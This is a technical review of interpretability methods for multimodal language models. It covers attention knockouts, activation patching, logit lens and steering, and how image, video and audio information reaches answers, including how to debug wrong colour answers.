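A deletion can therefore be harmless because the question never required the image, because the remaining visual tokens hold the same information, or because the text has already taken up what it needs. For the door question, three further runs would help to tell these cases apart:

1. Replace the photograph with a black picture, as before a knockout. If the model still answers "Wood", choose another question.
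2. Delete a random half of the door patches before the first layer. If the answer survives this but not the black picture, the other patches hold enough of the same information.
3. Delete all visual tokens at successive layers. If the answer fails after a deletion at layer 5 but survives one at layer 16, the model read the information it needed from the visual tokens between those layers.

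## Tracing long answers, conversations, audio and video

When a model answers "Wood", it predicts the word from the last position of the prompt, so a researcher only has to find out how and in which layers the image information reached that position. If the user asks for a description of the room instead, the model predicts each word from a new final position. The position that produces "wooden" can attend to the door patches again, or to earlier words of the answer that already carry information from them. A researcher tracing a long answer therefore has to intervene at different points in the answer as well as in different layers.

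The findings from single images apply best to multiple-choice questions about video and audio. The information in these tasks also passes mostly through the text tokens in the middle layers, and the last layers don't need the visual tokens. The findings apply less well to long answers, because models keep using the image as they generate the text.

### Scoring an answer of many words

The relative change in probability works well for a single-token answer. For a longer answer, one could multiply the probabilities of all its tokens, but small changes then compound. *FG-TRACER* (Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 125-token answer, the average length for its chart questions. If a knockout lowers the probability of every token by 5%, the probability of the whole answer falls by 99.8%, because 0.95¹²⁵ is about 0.002. Almost any knockout, in any layer, would therefore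 appear to have a large effect.

Their solution is to take the L-th root, where L is the number of tokens:

Δ = (p̂^(1/L) − p^(1/L)) / p^(1/L) × 100

Here p is the probability of the answer in the normal run, and p̂ is the probability of the same answer with the block applied. In the example, Δ is −5%.

The root can also hide a serious loss. Suppose a block cuts the probability of five important words to a tenth and leaves the other 120 tokens unchanged. Δ is then only −8.8%, although the model would probably no longer write those five words. The method also scores the original answer, so the model predicts each word with the original preceding words in its context. If these include "a toucan in a", the model can predict "cage" without the image.

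Saporita and colleagues ran nine-layer knockouts on LLaVA-1.5-13B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models answered questions about text in photographs (TextVQA), captioned COCO photographs, and reasoned step by step about charts (ChartQA). Most tests used about 2,000 correct answers, but LLaVA had only 400 on ChartQA.

Image information entered the text at depths consistent with those found in studies of one-word answers. In LLaVA-1.5, it entered in two stages starting in the earliest layers, as Zhang, Yadav and colleagues had found. It entered in a single stage in the other two models, in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL and starting at the first cross-attention layers of Llama-3.2-Vision.

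The direct route from the image to the last position mattered more for captions than in the GQA experiments. Blocking the current last position from attending to the image lowered the answer's probability in all three models, even in layers after most of the image information had moved to the text. The same happened on TextVQA, where answers are short, so answer length is not the only reason for the difference. Both tasks need details that the question doesn't name.

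For the chart questions, the researchers also supplied the finished reasoning and traced only the final answer. Blocking the text's access to the image then had almost no effect in Llama-3.2-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, and a small effect in LLaVA-1.5. In one example, the reasoning already gives the largest yellow bar "a value of 72", so the model only has to copy the number. The image may still have been needed to write the reasoning.

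### Which words need the image

Saporita and colleagues also calculated Δ for individual words. In Qwen2.5-VL's captions, stopping the text from attending to the image lowered the probability of "while" by up to 65.5% and "setting" by 64.8%, but "of" by only 4.9%. The probability of "image" fell by 0.6%, because the model starts many captions with "The image depicts". In Llama-3.2-Vision's chart reasoning, the probability of "examine" fell by 76.9% and that of "final" by 57.0%.

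They conclude that words for relations and procedures depend strongly on the image, while articles and prepositions come from language habits. The result for articles and prepositions is convincing. But "examine" and "final" don't describe anything visible in a chart, so the block may have changed how the model phrases its reasoning rather than removed a visual detail. The ranking also includes only the most frequent tenth of words, which leaves out most names of objects, so it can't show that "while" depends on the image more than "toucan" does.

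Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, designed a task in which it is clear which word needs the image. They paired photographs of fruit with unrelated maths puzzles and asked for a two-sentence answer, the first sentence beginning "The fruit in the image is" and the second giving the solution to the puzzle. They tested two sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL.

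At each step, they added up the attention from the current position to the image, the puzzle, the instruction and the earlier answer, averaged over all layers and heads. They then subtracted each part's average over all steps. Without this correction, the marker that opens the prompt seemed important in some models because it received about 30% of the attention at every step.

Attention to the image peaked when the model wrote the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when it wrote the number. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the peaks changed places. Attention to the image also stayed high for one more step, when the model processed the word "strawberry" that it had just written, so a peak can be related to the previous word.

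The researchers tested the peaks by blocking attention to the image in two ways. The first block applied only to the current position. The second applied to every position after the image, so that earlier text could not pass image information on. The table shows the percentage of times the models named the right fruit.

| Block | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
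|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Current position, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| All positions after the image, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| All positions after the image, at "The fruit in the image is" | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

The wider block lowered the scores of both 7B models by another 18 points, so earlier text positions had supplied some of the image information, much as they do in the backup route for one-word answers. Blocking the image while the model wrote the introductory words did not lower the score, because the model could attend to the image again when it named the fruit. The small gains in the last row mean little, since hiding the content-free opening marker raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score by about as much.

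The wrong answers differed between models. With the wider block, LLaVA-OneVision-7B defaulted to common fruits and answered "banana" for 579 of 927 pictures, although only 72 showed bananas. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B used a word from the maths puzzle in roughly half of its answers, as in "the fruit in the image is money". Qwen2.5-VL-7B often answered that there was no fruit.

Both Qwen models sometimes recovered after the block ended. One answer was "not oranges, its a close-up of oranges", which the automatic judge marked as correct. The accuracy of the whole answer can therefore overstate how much image information the model had while the image was blocked. To measure that, a researcher has to score the blocked word itself.

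The instruction mattered at a different moment, just as the models switched from the fruit to the puzzle. When the researchers blocked it then, the share of cases in which LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave a maths answer fell from 83.9% to 0.2%. A model can therefore give an incomplete answer because it has lost the instruction, even if it has all the image information it needs.

Gupta and colleagues also used the timing to improve answers. In a harder task, the models had to state how a spatial relation in a photograph differed from the one in its caption. The researchers multiplied attention to the image by about 11 at the first word of the answer that gave the image's relation, and attention to the caption by the same factor at the first word that gave the caption's relation. LLaVA-OneVision-7B then got both relations right in 49.8% of cases, up from 21.3%. Boosting attention to the image throughout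 the answer lowered the score to 8.6%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which already attended to the right source at the right time, gained only 2.7 points from a similar boost. The researchers knew when to intervene because the answer format was fixed, but they would not know this in an ordinary conversation.

### Answers that reason step by step

Osaka and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to reason in up to 120 words before giving its count. Blocking attention from the generated words to the image lowered accuracy, which it had not done when the model gave only the number.

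The loss depended on when the block began. For pictures of drawn shapes, a block that started after 32 tokens caused about two thirds as much loss as one that started after the first token. A block that started after 64 tokens caused little loss. For counting questions about photographs, the loss had already faded when the block started after 32 tokens.

The block did no harm when the researchers kept the instruction to reason but made the model start with the answer, so the instruction alone did not cause the loss. However, a longer answer also gives the block more steps to disrupt, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning itself requires the image.

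The researchers tested whether the fading depends on what the text already contains. When they gave the model a description that included every object's colour, which it needed in order to count, the block no longer lowered accuracy. The block still lowered accuracy when the description left out the colours, or when the model was given unrelated text of the same length instead.

### Follow-up questions

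A correct answer to one question may not contain the information needed to answer the next one. In another of Osaka and colleagues' tasks, the first question asks which quarter of a picture contains the only red triangle, and the second asks how many blue objects are in the same quarter. A correct first answer, such as "lower right", doesn't give the colours of the objects in that quarter.

With this reply in the conversation, blocking the new answer from attending to the image lowered accuracy. When the earlier reply also listed the colours and shapes of the objects in that quarter, the block barely lowered accuracy, even if the second question could not attend to the image either. A reply of the same length that listed only the shapes did not prevent the drop. InternVL3-14B showed the same difference between the replies.

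The model's own reasoning can also make up for the blocked image information. Answers mention the colours at different points, so the researchers timed the block separately for each answer, starting it either just before the first needed colour or just after the text contained enough to determine the count. The early block lowered the score by 16.7 points, and the late block did not lower it. When the second question had no access to the image, the early block lowered the score by 29.0 points and the late block by 1.4.

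A patching experiment makes it less likely that the early block had simply disrupted the model. The researchers kept the text's stored states but replaced the image's keys and values with those from a recoloured scene with a different correct count. This moved the model's answers towards the new count if done before the model had written the colours, but had no visible effect if done afterwards. By that later point the model may already have determined its answer, so writing the colours may not be why the replacement had no visible effect. The researchers ran these timed tests only on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and drawn scenes.

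The visible text doesn't fully determine how much the model still depends on the image. Osaka and colleagues replayed the first 64 tokens of an answer twice, once with the second question able to attend to the image and once without. They then blocked the image from the next token onward.

| Access when the model first wrote the 64 tokens | Access in the replay | Accuracy without the later block | Accuracy with it | Loss in points |
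|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87% | 81% | 6 |
| Yes | No | 80% | 66% | 14 |
| No | Yes | 83% | 67% | 16 |
| No | No | 69% | 33% | 36 |

The two replays in each pair contain the same words, but the later block lowered accuracy more when the question had not had access to the image. The hidden states behind the words must therefore differ in ways that affect the rest of the answer. In the last row, accuracy fell to what the model would get by always giving the same count, so the block could hardly have lowered it further.

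A system that deletes the image to save memory therefore can't rely on the transcript alone to decide when deletion is safe. Even when the current answer no longer needs the image, the user may next ask about something in it that nobody has mentioned.

### Connecting the frames of a video

A model receives the frames of a video one after another, so the visual tokens of a later frame can attend to those of earlier frames, which can't happen with a single image. Kim, Kim and Han (2025) studied this in *Map the Flow* using LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image model that they trained further on video questions. The model received eight frames of 144 tokens each.

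They blocked attention between frames in the first half of the layers, using questions that the model normally answered correctly. The last column of the table shows the loss divided by the largest loss possible before the model falls to chance.

| Question | Options | Accuracy lost, in points | Share of the possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two opposite actions is it? | 2 | 24.1 | 48% |
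| Which action came first? | 2 | 20.2 | 40% |
| In what order did the scenes appear? | 2 | 18.0 | 36% |
| Which way did the object move? | 4 | 44.8 | 60% |
| How many objects are moving? | 4 | 60.8 | 81% |

In one example, the model normally said that a purple sphere moved to the right, but it said left when attention between frames was blocked. Blocking this attention had little effect on the original image model, so the extra training had taught the model to combine frames. A trace that only follows information from the video to the text would miss this step.

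After that, the route resembles the one in the LLaVA studies of single images. Information moves from the video to the question in the early to middle layers, and from the question to the last position in the middle to late layers. The correct option again supplies most of the information that reaches the last position. For questions about actions, the option gets its information mainly from the video itself. For the question "Which direction does the gray cube move in the video?", information about the cube goes first to the question's other words and then to the option.

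Kim and colleagues also tested whether these connections are enough for the model to answer questions. They kept attention between frames, from video to question, and from question to last position only in the layers where blocking it had hurt performance. They also blocked attention directly from the video to the last position in every layer. With the remaining 42% of its attention connections, the model scored 51.2% on TVBench, compared with 51.5% with all of them. With a random 42%, it scored 40.1%.

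They had chosen the layers using TVBench questions, so a second benchmark, TOMATO, is a better check. The score on TOMATO fell from 30.2% to 29.2%, and to 23.1% with random connections. The text-mediated route is therefore enough for these questions. As with single images, this doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the direct route when it is open.

Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues report that in open-ended answers, words such as verbs take over the role of the answer options.

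### Adding sound

Models that process video with sound usually interleave the two, so that each short stretch of video tokens comes with the audio tokens from the same moment. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) traced both in the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Omni and Video-SALMONN2 Plus. Their main questions combine sight and hearing, such as one that asks what a man says just before he puts on a red jacket.

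As in image and video models, information moved from the audio and video to the question in the middle layers, then from the question to the last position in the late layers. Blocking the last position from attending to the audio and video had almost no effect. How much the audio and video each contributed depended on the task. Questions about who was speaking relied mainly on the video, while questions about what someone said relied on both.

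Attention between frames again mattered for almost every task, but attention between audio segments hardly mattered. The researchers suggest that the audio encoder has already combined the sound over time, whereas the language model has to connect the frames itself. Where information passed between video and audio, most of it went from video to audio. This is probably because each audio segment follows its frames in the input and can attend back to them.

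Attention maps were misleading here too. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which has 36 layers, the last position's attention to the video rose sharply at layer 31. That attention went to a few tokens with unusually large hidden states, like the attention sinks in image models. Preventing all text tokens from attending to video or audio from that layer onward changed accuracy only from 42.24% to 42.52%.

The researchers then deleted the video and audio tokens after layer 26 and deleted the question text, except for the answer options, after layer 29. On 1,047 questions from another benchmark, WorldSense, accuracy rose from 45.75% to 46.23%. The time to process the prompt fell by about 9% on the main benchmark. Some individual results mean little because the model was already close to chance. For example, it scored 26.4% on counting speech, where guessing gives 25%, so a deletion could hardly lower the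 score.

### Several separate images and sounds

Image information gathers at the question partly because the question comes after the image. Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested a different order, using a task where the model has to match one image or sound with one of four candidates of the other kind. The prompt gives the four candidates, then the question, then the item to match, and finally the option letters.

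In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, information from the candidates and the question reached the last position through the item to match. Blocking the last position from attending to the candidates or the question had almost no effect. The candidates also passed information to the option letters, which the last position used too. No measurable information went from the candidates to the question, although the question came after them.

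A researcher who blocked only the path from the candidates to the question would therefore find no effect and might conclude that the model didn't use the candidates. With several inputs, researchers have to treat every later item, including images and sounds, as a possible relay.

### When sound and picture disagree

A model can guess the sound of an ordinary clip from the picture. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* therefore used 500 clips, half of them with sound from another clip, and asked models to describe what they saw and heard. An automatic judge scored how well each description matched the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60% on the matched clips and 23% on the mismatched ones.

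Information about the missing sounds was still present inside the model. The researchers applied the logit lens to the audio tokens and found words for sources such as "drill" and "horse", some of them in Chinese. The judge scored these words 61.4% for how much of the sound they covered. This score isn't directly comparable with the 23%, because a list of decoded words can cover the right sounds without forming a correct description.

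The knockout is stronger evidence. The researchers asked the model to describe the sound in clips whose audio and video did not match. When they stopped the generated words from attending to the video in the final layers, the audio score rose by a relative 50% or so. Blocking attention to the audio instead lowered the score by up to 50%. The video had therefore been interfering with audio information that the model could use.

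Blocking either the audio or the video lowered the audio score by only about 10% on matched clips, so tracing only those clips would have missed most of this conflict.

The researchers suspect that the preference for vision comes from training. They gave the generated descriptions of the sound, word by word, to Qwen2.5-VL, the related model without audio. Of the tokens that described sounds, 85% were among that model's three most likely predictions. But this figure overstates how much came from the picture, because Qwen2.5-VL also received the earlier words of each description, which make many later words easy to predict.

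Suharitdamrong and colleagues dispute the conclusion that the model combines sound and picture in its deep layers. They suggest that the apparent late integration may be attention to sinks, though they acknowledge that captioning may work differently. Sinks can't easily explain the knockout results, because blocking late attention changed the descriptions, whereas blocking the sinks did no harm in the multiple-choice test on the same model.

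The task is a more likely explanation. A model can gather the information for a one-letter answer before the last layers, but a description requires new details for each word. The captions in *FG-TRACER* also depended on direct access to the image after most of the image information had moved to the text. Asking for both a letter and a description of the same clips, with the same layers blocked, would test this explanation.

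## Using a trace to debug a wrong answer

A user might upload a photograph of a blue strawberry and ask "What color is this strawberry?", and the model might answer "Red". The answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. The visual tokens may not encode the color blue. They may encode it, but that information may never reach the positions that produce the answer. Or it may reach them, but the association between strawberries and red that the model learned in training may outweigh it.

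Each fault needs a different repair, so it makes sense to test for them in the order in which the information travels.

| Question | Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the visual tokens contain the blue? | Decode the strawberry's patches, or train a probe on them | Go to the next question | Crop or enlarge the picture, raise the resolution or change the image encoder |
| Does the blue reach the question positions or the last position? | Swap hidden states with a run on a red strawberry, one group of positions at a time | Go to the next question | Strengthen attention to the strawberry's patches at the positions that should read them |
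| Does a prior belief override the blue? | Switch off the components that favour "Red" | Weaken those components, or steer the model towards the image | Look for another source of "Red", such as a caption in the prompt |

### Preparing the comparison

Rewording the question is worth trying before tracing anything. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tested eight wordings on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana. In three models, changing the original wording left the favoured colour the same in 93.9% of cases on average, but all eight wordings agreed on only 81.7% of the pictures. InternVL2-26B favoured the visible colour for 55–57% of pictures when the question began with "Can you tell me" or "Describe", and for more than 76% with the other wordings. If some wording gets the answer "Blue", it is an easy fix and also provides a successful run to compare with the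 failed one.

The obvious contrasting input is the same photograph with a red strawberry. The model answers "Red" to both pictures, so swapping hidden states between the two runs will probably not change the answer. The logit difference, "Blue" minus "Red", is more useful here. Suppose it is −1 for the blue strawberry and −9 for the red one. The blue then affected the output, raising the difference by 8, but not enough to change the answer. If the difference is −9 for both pictures, the blue had no effect on the choice between the two words. This comparison requires only two runs of the unmodified model.

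The result also depends on which run supplies the copied activations. Liu, Zhong and colleagues traced models' answers to questions about objects that were not in the picture. In their noise-and-restore test, components that pushed towards the right answer when the model was right pushed towards the wrong answer when it was wrong, in all five models. They suggest that expectations from language had taken over these components. A simpler explanation is that the restored outputs came from a run that ended in the wrong answer, so they would be expected to push the model back towards it. To find out what would correct an error, a researcher has to copy activations from a run in which the model answered correctly.

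### Is the blue in the visual tokens?

The simplest test applies the logit lens to the strawberry's patches and compares the rank of "blue" with the ranks of other colours. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) built a probe on this idea. They calculated the share of competing words that ranked below the correct one, in each layer and at each patch inside a box around the object. If the competitors are "red", "green", "yellow" and "white", and "blue" outranks three of them, the score is 0.75. A simple classifier then combined the scores from all the layers. A second probe checked whether the same region revealed what the object was.

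The study used about 6,000 photographs and asked about colour, material and shape. Both probes detected their targets in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. This suggests that the evidence needed for a correct answer was present in each model for most of its errors.

The probes make mistakes too, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They made the object harder to see, for example by blurring it, and measured how often the probes then reported no evidence:

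share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − P(none found) / P(none found after blurring)

If the probes detect no evidence in 20% of errors, and in 80% after blurring, the bound is 1 − 0.20 / 0.80 = 75%. Dividing by the second figure allows for false positives. The bound holds only if the probes detect no evidence at least as often when it is truly missing as they do after blurring. The lower bounds for the two models were 77.5% and 61.0%.

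However, the researchers gave the probes the object's location and a fixed list of possible answers, which the model doesn't get. If the blue strawberry sits in a bowl of red ones, the probes will read from the right berry, while the model may read from its neighbour. That error would count as unused evidence, even though the model's problem was finding the object.

*Arbitration Failure* reached a similar conclusion with other measures. In seven models, classifiers could detect the altered colour after a tenth of the layers, with an AUROC above 0.86. They were about as confident on pictures that the model got wrong as on those it got right. The paper acknowledges that classifiers trained on specific colours would be a more precise test. It also measured the distance between the hidden states for the recoloured picture and for the ordinary one. In most of the ten models, this distance was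 no smaller when the model answered wrongly. But in LLaVA-1.5-7B it was 20% larger on correct answers, so weak encoding may explain some of that model's errors.

A third approach is to redraw the picture from the visual tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, trained an image generator to reconstruct photographs from the hidden states at the visual tokens after the final layer, then used it on pictures of animals altered to have the wrong number of legs. Two people counted the legs in the reconstructions, and their counts matched the altered pictures in 93% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. The three models themselves almost never gave the correct count. The generator was trained only on real photographs, so it is unlikely to have added the extra legs itself.

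The visual tokens' hidden states at the final layer can't have affected the answer, because no later layer reads them. But because of the causal mask, whatever they contain about the picture must have come from the visual tokens in earlier layers, where the text tokens could have read it.

These results concern coarse features such as colour and number. Image encoders often lose fine textures and small objects, and no change inside the language model can recover them. If the tests find no blue, an easy first fix is to crop the photograph closely around the strawberry. If a trained probe finds blue but the logit lens does not, the lens missed colour information that was present.

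### Does the blue reach the text?

The researcher next swaps hidden states between the blue-strawberry and red-strawberry runs and records the logit difference. The researcher does this separately for the visual tokens, the question positions, the template positions and the last position, in each layer. If swapping the visual tokens changes nothing in any layer, information about the strawberry's color isn't reaching the output. A probe on the word "strawberry" can then show whether that information reached the question. If it did, the problem to fix is between the question and the last position. If it didn't, the question positions never received it from the visual tokens.

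*Arbitration Failure* did a version of this on nine models, with 100 recoloured pictures each. The researchers chose a middle layer for each model, copied hidden states at that layer from the run with the ordinary picture into the run with the recoloured one, and counted how often the answer changed from the visible colour to the usual one.

| Positions copied | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| All positions | 60–84% |
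| Visual tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text positions only | 0–2% |
| Last position only | 0–1% |

Copying every position reproduces the ordinary run's answer at any layer, so the first row can't show that the chosen layer matters, although the researchers treat it as proof. The 60–84% is only how often the model named the visible colour in one picture and the usual colour in the other.

At these middle layers, the visual tokens still determined the colour in the answer, which fits the direct route for naming objects found in the *Pathways* experiments. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying the visual tokens changed 57 answers, while copying all positions changed 82. Some colour information had therefore already reached the text positions, although copying those positions alone could not change the answer. In the three largest models, the visual tokens accounted for the whole effect.

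The near-zero effect at the last position is weaker evidence than it looks. In the three models for which the paper names the layer where the copy was made, that layer is just before the point where the visible colour overtakes the usual colour at the last position. A copy made there leaves the recoloured visual tokens in place, so later layers can read the visible colour from them again. The same copy a few layers later might have had a large effect.

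We also learn little from these patches about errors such as calling the blue strawberry red. When the model had already given the usual colour, copying states from the ordinary picture could not switch its answer to that colour. The experiment therefore shows how models get the colour right, while the paper relies on its measurements of the hidden states to study failures.

If the patches encode the blue but the text tokens don't receive it, raising attention to the patches is a reasonable repair. Veikherman and colleagues raised attention to the region of the object in question. This corrected twice as large a share of errors when their probes had found the evidence as when they hadn't, so it makes sense to check that the information is present before amplifying it.

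### Does a prior belief override it?

If the swaps show that the blue reaches the last position but the model still answers "Red", the logit lens at that position can show whether "Blue" or "Red" scores higher at each layer. In *Arbitration Failure*, the visible colour overtook the usual one at between 36% and 71% of the model's depth, depending on the model. Overtaking earlier did not make a model more reliable. In LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B, the visible colour overtook at similar depths, 60% and 66%, but it was ahead after the final layer in 96% of pictures in the first model and 58% in the second.

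The paper also reports that the final gap between the two logits predicts a model's success much better than the strength of its encoding does. This is almost true by definition, because the paper counts a success whenever the visible colour has the higher logit.

To test whether a prior belief caused the wrong answer, a researcher has to switch off the components that introduce that belief. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* looked for these components in five models from three families. It used recoloured objects and two questions, "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" The models did well on the first question, but on the second they gave the usual colour in only 18% to 56% of cases, because they reported the colour in the picture instead.

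The researchers kept the image fixed, copied activations at the last position between the two questions, and found that 2.5–4.8% of the attention heads helped determine the answer. Most were in the second half of the model. Setting these heads' outputs to zero changed 68–96% of the correct answers about the usual colour to the visible colour, but reversed only 0.8–7.5% of the correct answers about the visible colour. Answers from memory therefore depended on these heads much more than answers from the picture.

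For the strawberry, the test would be to zero the same heads while the model answers the question about the visible colour. If the answer changes to "Blue", the association between strawberries and red was influencing the answer through those heads. This extrapolation is reasonable but untested, because the study kept only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly. The result also depends on the contrast used to find the heads. When the researchers changed the picture instead of the question, zeroing the heads they found reversed up to 40.6% of the answers about the visible colour.

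Another useful check is to replace the photograph with the sentence "The strawberry is blue". If the model now answers "Blue", it can override its belief, and the problem is specific to evidence from images. Li, Li and colleagues compared pictures with sentences in six models. When told to rely on the evidence, the models followed a sentence 73.9% of the time and a picture 45.7% of the time. When told to ignore it, they did about equally well with both, 69.5% and 68.9%. The sentence is an easier test because it states the answer outright, but the comparison suggests that the models' main difficulty was using the picture.

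### Repairs for an overriding belief

The simplest fix is an instruction such as "Consider only the image", but the models Li, Li and colleagues tested followed such instructions poorly. On average, they responded correctly to both instructions for 14.7% of examples, giving the answer shown in the image when told to consider only the image and the usual answer when told to ignore it. Fine-tuning on one type of conflict raised this to 52.7%.

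The researchers then looked for the layers that settle the conflict by copying attention outputs at the last position. They did this in the fine-tuned models, because the original ones passed both tests on too few examples. The important layers formed a fairly narrow band in the middle to upper part of each model, and the widest covered 12 layers. They also trained a single vector u that could replace the instruction:

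h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

Here h is the hidden state at the last position and u has length 1. The first two terms remove the component of h along u, and the last adds a fixed amount c in that direction. One value of c steers the model towards the image and another towards its prior knowledge. In the original models, without any instruction in the prompt, steering raised the score from 14.7% to 37.7%, while a random vector in place of u lowered it to 5.9%.

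Someone still has to choose the value of c. A system that always steers towards the image will describe the blue strawberry correctly, but it will also answer "Blue" when a user asks what colour strawberries usually are.

*Arbitration Failure* also tested steering, by adding the average difference between recoloured and ordinary pictures to every position. In another test, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many separate features, to strengthen some features and weaken others. The largest gain, 3.8 percentage points, came from layer 3 of InternVL2-8B, where 14 of 293 answers improved and 3 got worse. Steering near the layer where the visible colour took the lead gained at most 0.3 points. As with editing facts in text models, the layer where a trace finds the decision was a poor place to change it. The gains may be slightly inflated because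 they are for the best of five layers in each model.

A repair for one type of error may not work on another. Liu, Zhong and colleagues identified components that were more active when a model said "Yes" to an absent object, and scaled down their outputs. This reduced these false answers by 40% to 76% in relative terms and lowered accuracy by no more than two points. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the rate of false answers fell from 5.0% to 3.0% on 400 test questions, a difference of at most eight answers. Scaling random components did not help. On another benchmark, the same repair reduced errors about attributes such as colour in only two of the five models, by 23% and 17%. To fix the strawberry error, a developer would need to trace errors about colour, because the components identified using absent objects may not be the ones that cause it.

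Editing the model's weights, as MultEdit does to insert missing facts, would be a mistake here. The model has correctly learned that strawberries are usually red, and only its answer about this picture is wrong.

### Why the studies find different locations

One of these studies finds the decisive information in the visual tokens, two find it at the last position, and *Instruction Anchor* finds it in the words of the instruction. Much of this disagreement could come from differences in what each study changed.

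| Study | What differed or conflicted | Where the researchers intervened | What mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arbitration Failure* | The object's colour in the picture | Hidden states at all positions or one group, in one middle layer | Visual tokens |
| *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* | The question, with the picture fixed | Hidden states, heads and feed-forward outputs at the last position | A few heads, mostly in the second half |
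| Li, Li and colleagues | The instruction, with the picture fixed | Attention outputs at the last position, after fine-tuning | A narrow band in the middle to upper layers |
| Liu, Zhong and colleagues | Noise on the visual tokens | Whole attention and feed-forward outputs | Middle to late layers for right answers, mostly early layers for false ones |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | A text in the prompt that contradicts the picture | Attention to the image and text, and heads at the instruction positions | Instruction positions, with the choice made in deep layers |

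When the two runs differ only in the question or instruction, copying the visual tokens from one to the other changes nothing, so the experiment can't detect their role, however much the model uses them. It shows where the model chooses between sources. When only the picture differs, the experiment traces the colour information, which starts in the visual tokens. *Arbitration Failure* and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* used recoloured pictures from the same collection but identified different places in the model, and both results can be correct.

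The source of the competing answer also differs. In the experiments by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the prompt contains it, and the instruction positions can attend to it there. The association between strawberries and red is stored in the model's weights, and feed-forward blocks or attention heads can add it at any position. It would be useful to run all these interventions on the same pictures with the same model. Until someone does, a developer is better off using the study whose conflict most resembles the error they are debugging.

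### Reading what a located vector contains

Activation patching can show that a vector matters without showing what information it contains. The logit lens gives a rough idea of that information. Neo and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5 on 170 photographs with a large object, about half the picture's width and a third of its height. In the best layer for each photograph, usually a late one around layer 26, the top word was the object's name at an average of 23.7% of the object's image patches. In Qwen2-VL-2B, on 253 photographs, the average was only 6.5%.

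The remaining patches may still contain information about the object. On a patterned sweater, some patches decoded to "diam", probably the start of "diamond", and to "cross", which describe the pattern accurately but don't count as the object's name. Other patches decoded to the right concept in another language. It therefore helps to include capitalised forms, versions with a leading space and translations when looking for a word such as "blue". In *Arbitration Failure*, counting six written forms of each colour improved the visible colour's average rank in BLIP-2 from 170 to 2.8. Zhang, Xu and colleagues added Chinese words to their lists because middle layers often decoded to them.

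The caption method by Krojer and colleagues, described in the first section, found a fitting description for far more visual tokens than the logit lens did. The results aren't directly comparable with Neo and colleagues' figures, because the GPT-5 judge accepted any of five words, including words for things elsewhere in the picture. The judge agreed substantially with people (Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The caption method is practical for debugging because a search takes about 29 milliseconds per image once the captions are stored.

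However, the lens can only return words from its collection of captions. Ordinary captions probably mention many red strawberries and few blue ones, so the nearest match to a blue strawberry might come from a sentence about a red one. Comparing the matches for the blue and red versions of the photograph would show whether the lens distinguishes them at all.

The visual tokens that even this method can't describe may hold positions, textures or relations that no single word expresses, or information that the model never uses. The reconstructions by Li, Li and colleagues don't need words and preserve shapes, colours and numbers of legs, but they blur fine textures. A probe can find a property that has no obvious word, but only if the researcher thought to look for it.

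Content that can be read from a vector may also have no effect on the answer. Using the logit lens, Neo and colleagues found numbers in the background patches of a picture of apples, possibly a count of the apples. When they removed those tokens, the model's description didn't change, and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens. A researcher who reads "blue" from a vector therefore still has to change that vector and see whether the answer changes.

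### Why boosting the last position may not help

A natural fix is to make the last position attend more to the image. Suppose the last position gives the strawberry's patches a weight of 0.05, the question 0.40 and everything else 0.55. Tripling the patches' weight and then rescaling all the weights to sum to 1 raises the patches to 0.136 and lowers the question's weight to 0.364. This brings in more information about the blue color along the direct route.

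On the text-mediated route, the fault may lie at an earlier position. The representation at "strawberry" may encode red from the model's memory instead of blue from the picture. Boosting the last position's attention to the image doesn't change that representation, so the last position still reads "red" from the question, with slightly less weight. The heads that read from the question may also be unable to use unprocessed visual tokens, particularly for questions about relations.

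Zhang, Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the position matters. Blocking the generated words from attending directly to the image or the conflicting text had little effect, unlike the blocks on the instruction positions described earlier. In over 95% of the cases in which the model followed the instruction, the logit lens at the instruction positions favoured the model's eventual answer by the deeper layers, so the choice was mostly complete before the last position could add anything.

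They then took cases in which the model had followed the wrong source and amplified 30 heads at the instruction positions. The model followed the right source in up to about 60% of these cases. The score could only rise, since every case started as a failure, but amplifying 30 random heads raised it much less. Too much amplification damaged the model's language.

A repair at the question positions must act during prefill, because a boost that starts with the first generated word leaves the stored representations of the question unchanged. For the strawberry, a developer could boost attention from the question positions to the strawberry's patches in one run and from the last position in another. If only the first run produces "Blue", the text-mediated route is the better place for a repair. If the second run produces it, the direct route can supply the colour, but this doesn't prove that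 the original fault was there.

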